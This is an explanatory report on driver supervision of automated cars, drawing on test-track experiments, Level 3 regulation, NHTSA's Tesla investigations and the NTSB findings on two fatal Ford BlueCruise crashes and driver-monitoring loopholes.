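Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. The 16 people who had only read the manual experienced an earlier failure, when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. The group was small, but this suggests that one mistake by the car doesn't necessarily prepare a driver for a different one.

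Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. "I thought that the car would brake or stop," one said. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos to see when each of the 76 drivers reacted. High-trust and low-trust drivers both first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. The typical low-trust driver then began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. About half of those who crashed never steered, a third never put a hand on the wheel,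 and none braked.

These drivers had no time to wait. At 70 km/h, a car needs about 27 metres to stop under hard braking, so when the object reappears 60 metres ahead, the driver has some 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before they must brake. Swerving allows a little longer, but every driver who avoided the object was steering at least a second before reaching it. Many of these drivers saw the obstacle but failed at the next step required of a backup, which is deciding to intervene.

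That explanation probably doesn't cover everyone. Ten of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the object until the car in front swerved, even though they had been facing it when it was visible earlier. Some may have looked at it without taking it in. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have attributed their inaction to trust in hindsight.

The setting may also have raised the crash rate, since fewer people would risk a collision on a real road. The track had no other traffic, the objects were soft, and two researchers were sitting in the back. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some thought that hitting it probably wouldn't be dangerous.

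However, a simulator experiment points the same way. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared how drivers responded to pedestrians and other hazards with and without automation. With automation, they began to brake or steer significantly later and came closer to a collision. The researchers found only an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it was due to chance.

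### When the car asks first

The obstacle wasn't too hard to avoid. In their timing experiment, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza again hid the inflatable car behind a lead car. All 15 people who drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver, avoided it. So did all 33 who had received a takeover request, even though they had been free to ignore the road until the request.

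People with a phone in their hands did better than people who had been supervising, probably because the request made it clear who was driving. By the time the obstacle reappeared, the drivers with phones had switched the automation off and a recorded voice had told them to drive the car, so they had no reason to wait for the car to act.

None of the 33 drivers crashed, but with so few drivers the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. The experiment also gave the automation a large advantage, because the request to take over came at least 6 seconds before the obstacle reappeared. A real car could give that much warning of the end of a motorway or of roadworks on its map, but not of an obstacle its sensors had missed. The result supports giving drivers an early, unmistakable request when the car can foresee a problem, but it doesn't apply to the silent failures that supervising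 drivers have to catch.

### What the rules for Level 3 require

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, sets conditions for approving Level 3 systems on motorways. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. When the driver has to take over, the car must sound an alert, keep driving, and make the alert more insistent within 4 seconds.

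If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, as Pipkorn notes. Regulation 157 calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre. Unless the car has a serious fault, it can't begin the manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the first alert. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the alert has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

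These rules rely mostly on the car. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while stopping, so it may have to drive itself for about half a kilometre after detecting that the driver needs to take over. The driver has time to put down a phone, and a driver who doesn't respond shouldn't cause a crash.

Three risks remain. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, as the Honda in San Antonio was. A driver may also respond to the alert quickly without understanding the traffic, and 10 seconds is less than the 15 that drivers on public roads took to start watching the road normally. And if the car doesn't detect its own failure, nobody else has a duty to watch for it.

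Alerts that escalate can also encourage people to wait. Epple, Roche and Brandenburg tested takeover requests that began with a warning and ended with an alarm. Drivers could take over at any point in between, but many waited for the alarm, which led to more crashes. A car that can stop itself should prevent most such crashes, but drivers who know about the automatic stop may have even less reason to hurry.

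### The short record of Level 3 cars

Few people have bought a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons equipped with a system for congested motorways in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds of up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in 2024. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, after weak demand and high costs. China had approved its first two Level 3 models a month earlier, for limited use on certain roads.

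The record of these cars can't show much about safety yet. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 126 million kilometres of motorway driving. A Level 3 fleet would have to drive about 380 million kilometres without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. At 60 km/h that is 6.3 million hours, or one year of driving by 63,000 cars that each use the system for 100 hours. Even then the comparison would favour the Level 3 fleet, because serious injuries are less likely in slow traffic jams than on motorways in general.

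Crash counts would also be a weak measure of how well drivers take over, since the car is supposed to stop safely when they don't respond. A better record would list every takeover request, how long the driver took, where the driver was looking when control passed, and how often the car had to stop by itself. A few thousand cars could produce useful data of this kind within months.

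## What do investigations of Tesla crashes show about the driver's part?

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that nobody means to hurt them, which could change how they behave. Reconstructions of real crashes are therefore a useful check on the experiments. Tesla crashes are especially well documented because the cars usually send data to the company after a serious crash, whereas most rival makers wait for a customer to file a claim. The largest set of reconstructions comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead.

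### Three early crashes

The NTSB had already investigated three fatal Autopilot crashes that later ones resembled. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning across the road. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Model X left its lane where the motorway divides, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier. Its driver was probably playing a game on a phone. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 hit the side of a lorry crossing the road, about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot.

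All three Tesla drivers died, and neither they nor their cars took evasive action. In each case, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, along with a Tesla design that allowed both. It also blamed the lorry drivers at Williston and Delray Beach for failing to give way. After Williston, the NTSB asked carmakers to restrict the use of such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use.

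### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA's defect investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation and can move on to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. The agency began investigating Autopilot after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. The investigation became an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022 and ended in April 2024. By the end of August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

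They did this in two stages, the first more thorough than the second, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, they examined camera video, vehicle logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and the driver's inputs around a crash. The other 510 crashes came from Standing General Order reports over the following year. For these, they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some.

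| NHTSA's classification | First review | Second review | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
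| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489. Those 489 include 16 of the 29 fatal crashes and all the crashes classified under Full Self-Driving Beta, so the conclusions apply only to Autopilot. NHTSA may also have missed some poor supervision by setting aside crashes that another vehicle caused, since an alert driver can sometimes avoid a crash that is someone else's fault.

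The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries in the frontal crashes, but that count covers only the first review. The agency published no injury count for the second, so the true number is probably higher.

Investigators never learned of some other crashes. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or a poor phone signal can also stop the data from getting through. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, some of them possibly severe, that Tesla's cars had not reported to the company.

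### The last seconds before a frontal crash

The 211 frontal crashes most closely match the silent failures in the experiments. Something was in the car's path, Autopilot didn't avoid it, and the driver was supposed to step in.

Investigators estimated how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, to judge whether drivers had enough time to react. They had enough data for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first review. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. So in 59 crashes, or 54%, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

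At 70 mph, a driver who first sees a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead has 2.8 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time, which is enough for most people who are paying attention. A driver who sees it only two seconds ahead cannot stop in time, but might swerve or at least hit it more slowly. According to NHTSA's summary, an attentive driver had time to "avoid or mitigate" all 211 crashes, but when the obstacle was visible for the shortest times, the driver could only have mitigated the crash.

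Investigators also used the recorders and logs to find out what the driver did in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered less than a second before impact or not at all in 78%. One second of hard braking slows a car from 70 mph to only about 54 mph.

NHTSA doesn't say how many drivers could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more and still braked in the last second or not at all. If all 135 incidents were among the same 143 frontal crashes, they include at least 51 of the 59 drivers who had five seconds or more. Only about 24 of the 135 drivers braked earlier than the last second. Even if all 24 were among those 51, at least about 27 drivers could have seen the hazard for five seconds and still braked in the last second or not at all.

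Two of the crashes NHTSA describes happened in 2023. In Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, in a crash much like the one at Williston seven years earlier. In North Carolina, another Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it, and could have avoided hitting the child or at least reduced the harm.

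NHTSA concluded that the drivers weren't sufficiently engaged in driving, but the braking and steering records alone can't establish that. The Volvo test-track experiments showed that a driver can watch the road and still not act. Some of the Tesla drivers may also have seen the hazard and waited for the car to brake, and NHTSA gives no figures for where they were looking.

The drivers had generally done what the car required. By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2022, it had found that drivers in most of the crashes it had examined had their hands on the wheel as required. The 2024 analysis again found that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. Those criteria depended on torque at the steering wheel, so a driver could meet them with a hand on the wheel while unaware of what was ahead. This agrees with the Volvo experiments, in which requiring hands on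 the wheel did not reduce crashes.

### When a driver cancels the steering by accident

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that manages its speed. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with no automatic steering, and a driver who hadn't noticed the change might not steer either.

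In its first review, NHTSA attributed 55 crashes to this sequence. In most of them, a single car ran off the road, and 43 of the 55 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. At 60 mph, a typical car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane crosses the line in about two seconds if it points just one degree to the side.

In these crashes, the driver had taken over part of the driving without knowing it. This is a form of mode confusion rather than a failure to catch the automation's mistake. Noticing a hazard, the usual step, comes too late to help much. The driver first has to notice that the division of work has changed, which is hard to do when the car keeps moving at the same speed.

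Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel may have added to the problem. A light force on the wheel satisfied the check, but a stronger one switched off Autosteer, so a driver trying to satisfy the check could switch off Autosteer by accident. NHTSA does not say how often this happened.

When the driver steered, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which would leave them less ready for an emergency.

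In the 145 crashes on slippery roads, drivers had even less chance to intervene, because the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. Their best chance of preventing these crashes was to not use Autopilot in conditions where Tesla advised against it.

### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA found a mismatch between Autopilot's "weak usage controls" and its "high control authority". Autopilot was easy to switch on, did most of the driving and operated in conditions outside those Tesla recommended, but it required little evidence that the driver was paying attention. A less capable system with equally weak checks might have kept its driver busier. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", since rivals used words such as "assist" that suggest the driver still has a role.

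NHTSA based the comparison on the systems' design and the circumstances of the crashes. It didn't rely on crash counts, because Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically and other makers' cars mostly don't. That was sensible, but it means we can't tell from the investigation how many of the 211 frontal crashes a stricter system would have prevented.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838) to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Tesla said it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis, but its filing accepted that the controls might be insufficient to prevent driver misuse in some circumstances. NHTSA also described misuse, but called it foreseeable and therefore something Tesla should have designed for. Tesla and NHTSA disagree more about who was responsible for what the drivers did than about what they did. Tesla also argues that its cars crash less often with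 driver assistance on, but case files like these can't settle whether that is true.

### The failures that drivers caught

The main limit of all these investigations is that they start from crashes. Investigators seldom hear about failures that drivers corrected, so they can't calculate the share that drivers missed. The crash reports would look the same whether the 143 frontal crashes in the first review came from 1,430 dangerous failures, of which drivers missed one in ten, or from 1.43 million, of which they missed one in 10,000.

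For the same reason, the 82% figure doesn't mean that most supervising drivers brake too late. Drivers who brake promptly usually avoid the crash, or make it mild enough that no airbag fires and Tesla may never learn of it. Drivers who brake late would therefore make up most of the crash reports even if they were rare on the road. Some people driving without Autopilot also hit things without braking, but NHTSA doesn't give a figure for similar crashes of that kind.

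The reports can establish that drivers who satisfied the car's checks still failed to react to hazards in plain view, and that this was not an isolated event. To estimate how often it happens, someone would have to review a sample of driver takeovers and judge which would otherwise have ended in a crash.

### Full Self-Driving and the attentive driver

Owner complaints fill a small part of this gap, because people also complain about failures that did not end in a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of Teslas that had broken traffic laws with Full Self-Driving on. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the evaluation began with 58 reports, which included 23 injuries and no deaths. Only 14 of the reports involved a crash. Complaints can't provide a miss rate either, since most drivers who correct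 a mistake probably never report it.

The most common reports concerned cars that went through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, the Tesla ran a red light at a junction and hit other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

At least some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before setting off. This failure is hard for a driver to catch, because a car that has just stopped correctly gives little reason to expect trouble. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared covers nine metres in three seconds, which can be enough to put it in the path of crossing traffic. In that time the driver has to notice the movement, realise the light is still red and brake.

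NHTSA is therefore asking whether sudden manoeuvres can "forestall the driver's supervision" by leaving even an attentive driver too little time. In EA22002 it had mostly asked why drivers failed to use the time they had.

By December 2025 the number of reports had grown to 80. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing the car's warnings, its estimate of the driver's attention and everything the driver did with the controls. These data are needed to distinguish a driver who wasn't watching from one who had no chance to intervene. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until April 13, 2026, to describe its own tests and software changes.

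A second investigation concerns poor visibility. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when conditions such as glare degrade the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says six more recent incidents may be related.

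In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, Full Self-Driving didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact, too late to help much. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Low sun can dazzle the driver as well as the cameras. The driver would then miss more of the car's mistakes in the same conditions where the car makes more of them. Multiplying the car's average error rate by the driver's average miss rate would therefore underestimate the number of crashes.

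Tesla responds that it has improved the system. It began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis suggests that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem with glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to under-report such crashes.

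Both investigations were still open in December 2026.

### The driver who overrode the car

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph limit. It went straight through the junction where the street ended and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the authorities that the car's driver assistance was on.

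The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly support that account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, had said the same a few days after the crash, and added that the pedal was still down after the impact. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the system drives slowly through residential streets.

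The pedal data don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have wanted to go faster, or he may have been trying to take over and mistaken it for the brake. Mistaking the pedal would be a failed takeover, at the step where the driver has to use the right control. Speeding up on purpose would reveal little about how well people supervise automation. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

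The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It expected its investigation to take 12 to 24 months, according to TTNews' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, so its final report is unlikely before the middle of 2027. The report is worth waiting for because many people blamed Autopilot for a fatal Model S crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, until the NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the scene and found that Autosteer was not available on that part of the road.

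### What the latest filings leave out

Tesla's newest crash reports contain much less detail than the files NHTSA had for EA22002. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert believes Teslas also cover the most miles with driver assistance of any make, so the total alone doesn't show that they are more dangerous. Tesla has withheld the written narrative from 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

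Lambert has been matching the details that remain public, such as the town, time and car model, to local news reports of fatal crashes. In one crash, in Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same investigation.

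Another crash that Lambert matched to a report shows how little can be learned about the driver from such reports. On August 22, 2026, a Model Y in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of a highway, crossed the grass median and hit an oncoming car, killing the other driver. Police said that the Tesla's driver had lost control. According to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Because the reporting window is 30 seconds, the system may have been off by the time of the crash. The car may have steered itself off the road while its driver did nothing. Or the driver may have cancelled the steering without noticing, as in the 55 crashes NHTSA identified, or taken over deliberately and then lost control. The car's logs would probably show which of these happened.

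## Can a car keep its driver attentive?

Many of the Tesla drivers whose crashes NHTSA studied had passed the car's test of attention and still hit something in plain view. The obvious remedy is a better driver monitoring system. It needs a sensor, a rule for deciding when the driver has stopped paying attention, and a response when that happens. Two fatal crashes involving Fords with driver-facing cameras show how the sensor and the rule can fail.

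### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor measures the twisting force the driver applies to the steering wheel. It can't detect where the driver is looking. It can also miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, so an attentive driver may get a warning. A weight hung on the rim can prevent the warning even when nobody is holding the wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque, during which a car at 70 mph covers 470 metres.

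A camera comes closer to measuring attention. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E it sits on top of the steering column, and software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the infotainment screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when that zone is the windscreen. According to the NTSB, the estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. At a distance of 100 metres that is about 7 metres, or two lanes, so the camera can't reliably distinguish a look at the car ahead from a look at the car beside it. It also can't detect whether the driver has taken in what they are looking at.

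Ford's camera software checked only for distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only while a person is steering, so it is unavailable when BlueCruise is on, even though people in the sleep experiment described earlier were sleepier when supervising than when driving.

The rule for raising an alert matters as much as the sensor. BlueCruise alerted drivers once they had looked away from the windscreen for five seconds. If they were looking at the instruments, a message appeared there, and a chime followed three seconds later if they didn't look up. Drivers looking anywhere else got the message and the chime together. If they still didn't look up, the sound became continuous and the car added an alert that they could feel. As a last resort, the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

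Some systems also lock out drivers who ignore too many alerts. A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond, but it depends on the same sensors and timers as the alerts, so it doesn't affect a driver who has learned to satisfy them without paying attention.

### San Antonio: a timer that a glance could reset

The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash was following directions to a charging station on the infotainment screen. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and police found no sign that he was intoxicated. The car alerted him twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert meant he had looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight.

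A recorder captured his last five seconds. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2, for a total of one second on the road. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert, despite looking away 96% of the time. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices, so a rule based on single glances would have allowed all three.

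His glances at the road were too short to be much use. At night, a driver recognises a stopped car largely because its image grows. An object of width w, at distance d, approached at speed v, expands in the driver's view at a rate of about

w × v / d².

A common estimate is that people start to notice the expansion at about 0.003 radians a second. For a car 1.75 metres wide, approached at 74.7 mph, that happens about 140 metres away, or 4.2 seconds before impact. The driver had to start braking hard about 80 metres away, or 2.4 seconds before impact. He therefore had roughly 1.8 seconds in which he could see that the Honda was stationary and still stop, and in that time he looked at the road once, for 0.4 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He might have had longer than 1.8 seconds, because at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

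Traffic on Interstate 10 was sparse that night, so the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car, which probably made his short glances even less useful. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people often needed less than half a second to detect it. When only 1% of the clips did, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

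The second alert is the most instructive detail because it came early enough for the driver to brake. Eight seconds before impact, the Honda was about 270 metres away, and he had 5.6 seconds before he needed to brake hard. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for some 12 seconds. The alerts did not escalate, so the monitor presumably got him to look up, but he returned to the screen without noticing the hazard.

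### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was doing 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, apparently to help. The crash killed the drivers of the two stopped cars, one of whom was standing in the road while the other was getting out of his car. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

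The Ford's driver was drunk. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but investigators couldn't establish when she had used the drug.

She received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the camera software recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her as attentive, this time with high confidence. A still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before the impact, suggests she was not paying attention. It shows her forearms resting on the wheel and her left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the wheel.

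The object was probably a phone. Phone records show that she wasn't calling or texting, but investigators never gained access to the phone and couldn't find out whether she was using an app.

Investigators then tested whether the camera could have missed it. At a Ford site in Michigan, they put a stand-in driver in a parked 2022 Mach-E and matched his position to the image from the crash. Ford set the monitoring system to run as though BlueCruise were on. The stand-in looked at marks on and just below the windscreen, and at a phone he held upright or sideways above the wheel.

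In both positions, the software classified a look at the phone as a look through the windscreen. When he put the phone away and looked at the top of the steering wheel, the software correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The software seems to have misclassified looks at the phone because they were at about the height of the road, and the camera, which faces the driver, could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

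This test used one man in one stationary car, and he was three inches taller than the woman he was standing in for. It shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, but not whether she did or how reliably the same position would evade the camera on the road.

Philadelphia is also harder to interpret than San Antonio. At 45 mph the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds, compared with about five at the speed she was going. Another car swerved around the Elantra just ahead of her and may have hidden it for part of that time. And with that much alcohol in her blood, she might have missed a stopped car while looking straight at it. In that case, a camera that tracks only gaze would have correctly recorded that her eyes were on the road but failed to detect that she was unable to act as the backup.

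Both drivers had more responsibility than they probably realised. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford set this limit to keep the car from braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns about the system's limits in general terms but doesn't mention this one. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acted only on detections with its highest confidence rating. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest rating.

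### What a stricter monitor would do

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, requires a monitoring system to do more before it gives a car its top rating. The table compares its requirements with what the NTSB found in the two Fords.

| Behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
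| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone near the top of the wheel | Classified as looking ahead | System must detect it |

The longer reset could have made the most difference in San Antonio. A three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier, but the Honda would have been even farther away and harder to recognise. An alert that continued until the driver had watched the road for two seconds would have given him a better chance of noticing that the black thing was getting bigger.

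Even under this standard, a driver could look away 59% of the time without ever getting an alert, if two seconds of looking ahead clears the count. The driver would only have to alternate 2.9 seconds of looking away with 2 seconds of looking ahead.

In its March 2026 findings, the NTSB said there was an "urgent need" for US performance standards for these systems. It recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, detect whether drivers are looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to tighten a speed setting that lets drivers cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit.

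The NTSB can only make recommendations, and in 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring systems. Six years later, NHTSA was still doing research and SAE had never replied. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement also applies when a person is driving by hand.

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The NTSB was criticising the design of the timer, which reset after 0.2 seconds as Ford had intended, so Ford's first point doesn't contradict the NTSB.

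### How drivers learn to satisfy the reminders

Two crashes can't show how drivers respond to reminders in general. A field study that the NTSB cites provides better evidence. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), from IIHS and MIT, lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people for a month each. With Autopilot on, the drivers got an initial warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

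Drivers usually responded to the reminders within a few seconds, and fewer alerts escalated after the first week. But as drivers gained experience, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each alert stopped. They also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the alerts.

The video suggests that these drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how little it took to stop the alert. An engineer who saw only the car's data might conclude that they were improving, since they responded promptly and rarely reached the later warnings. The sample was small, and the drivers were new to Autopilot. Still, one would expect this pattern when nudging the wheel is enough to silence the alert.

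Drivers may also take the monitor as a sign that the system is safe. In an IIHS survey of people who regularly used systems from three makers, users of all three said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving by hand, and thought it was safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, and was highest among owners of Super Cruise, which watches the driver with a camera. Camera monitoring clearly hadn't convinced many of them that they were still the backup. But the survey doesn't show that the camera made them complacent, because Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and works only on certain roads.

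IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its testers check whether a system notices when the driver looks away or holds a phone-sized object. They also try to defeat the system, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. BlueCruise was among the eleven, although the NTSB says both IIHS and Consumer Reports rated it favourably compared with its rivals. The two organisations disagreed about some cars.

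These ratings are useful for finding loopholes, but they can't predict how many failures a driver will catch, because no tester has to notice that the car is about to hit something.

### Did Tesla's recall make drivers pay attention?

Tesla's recall of December 2023, 23V-838, could have provided a large test of driver safeguards, since it changed them on every recalled car through a software update. NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla about two months earlier, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The update strengthened the warnings and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla also promised "eventual suspension from Autosteer use" for drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained responsibility, according to Teslarati.

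In April 2024, on the day it closed its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether this remedy was adequate. Its early findings included at least 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also tested cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

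The second finding is more informative. A driver who covers the camera, or whose camera can't see in the dark, would wait just as long for the first warning as before the update. The update might still have helped when the camera had a clear view. Twenty crashes could be evidence that it failed or that it succeeded, depending on how many there would have been without it, which nobody can work out from the count alone.

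Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that a driver could easily reverse it. This further weakened the remedy, because the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose one.

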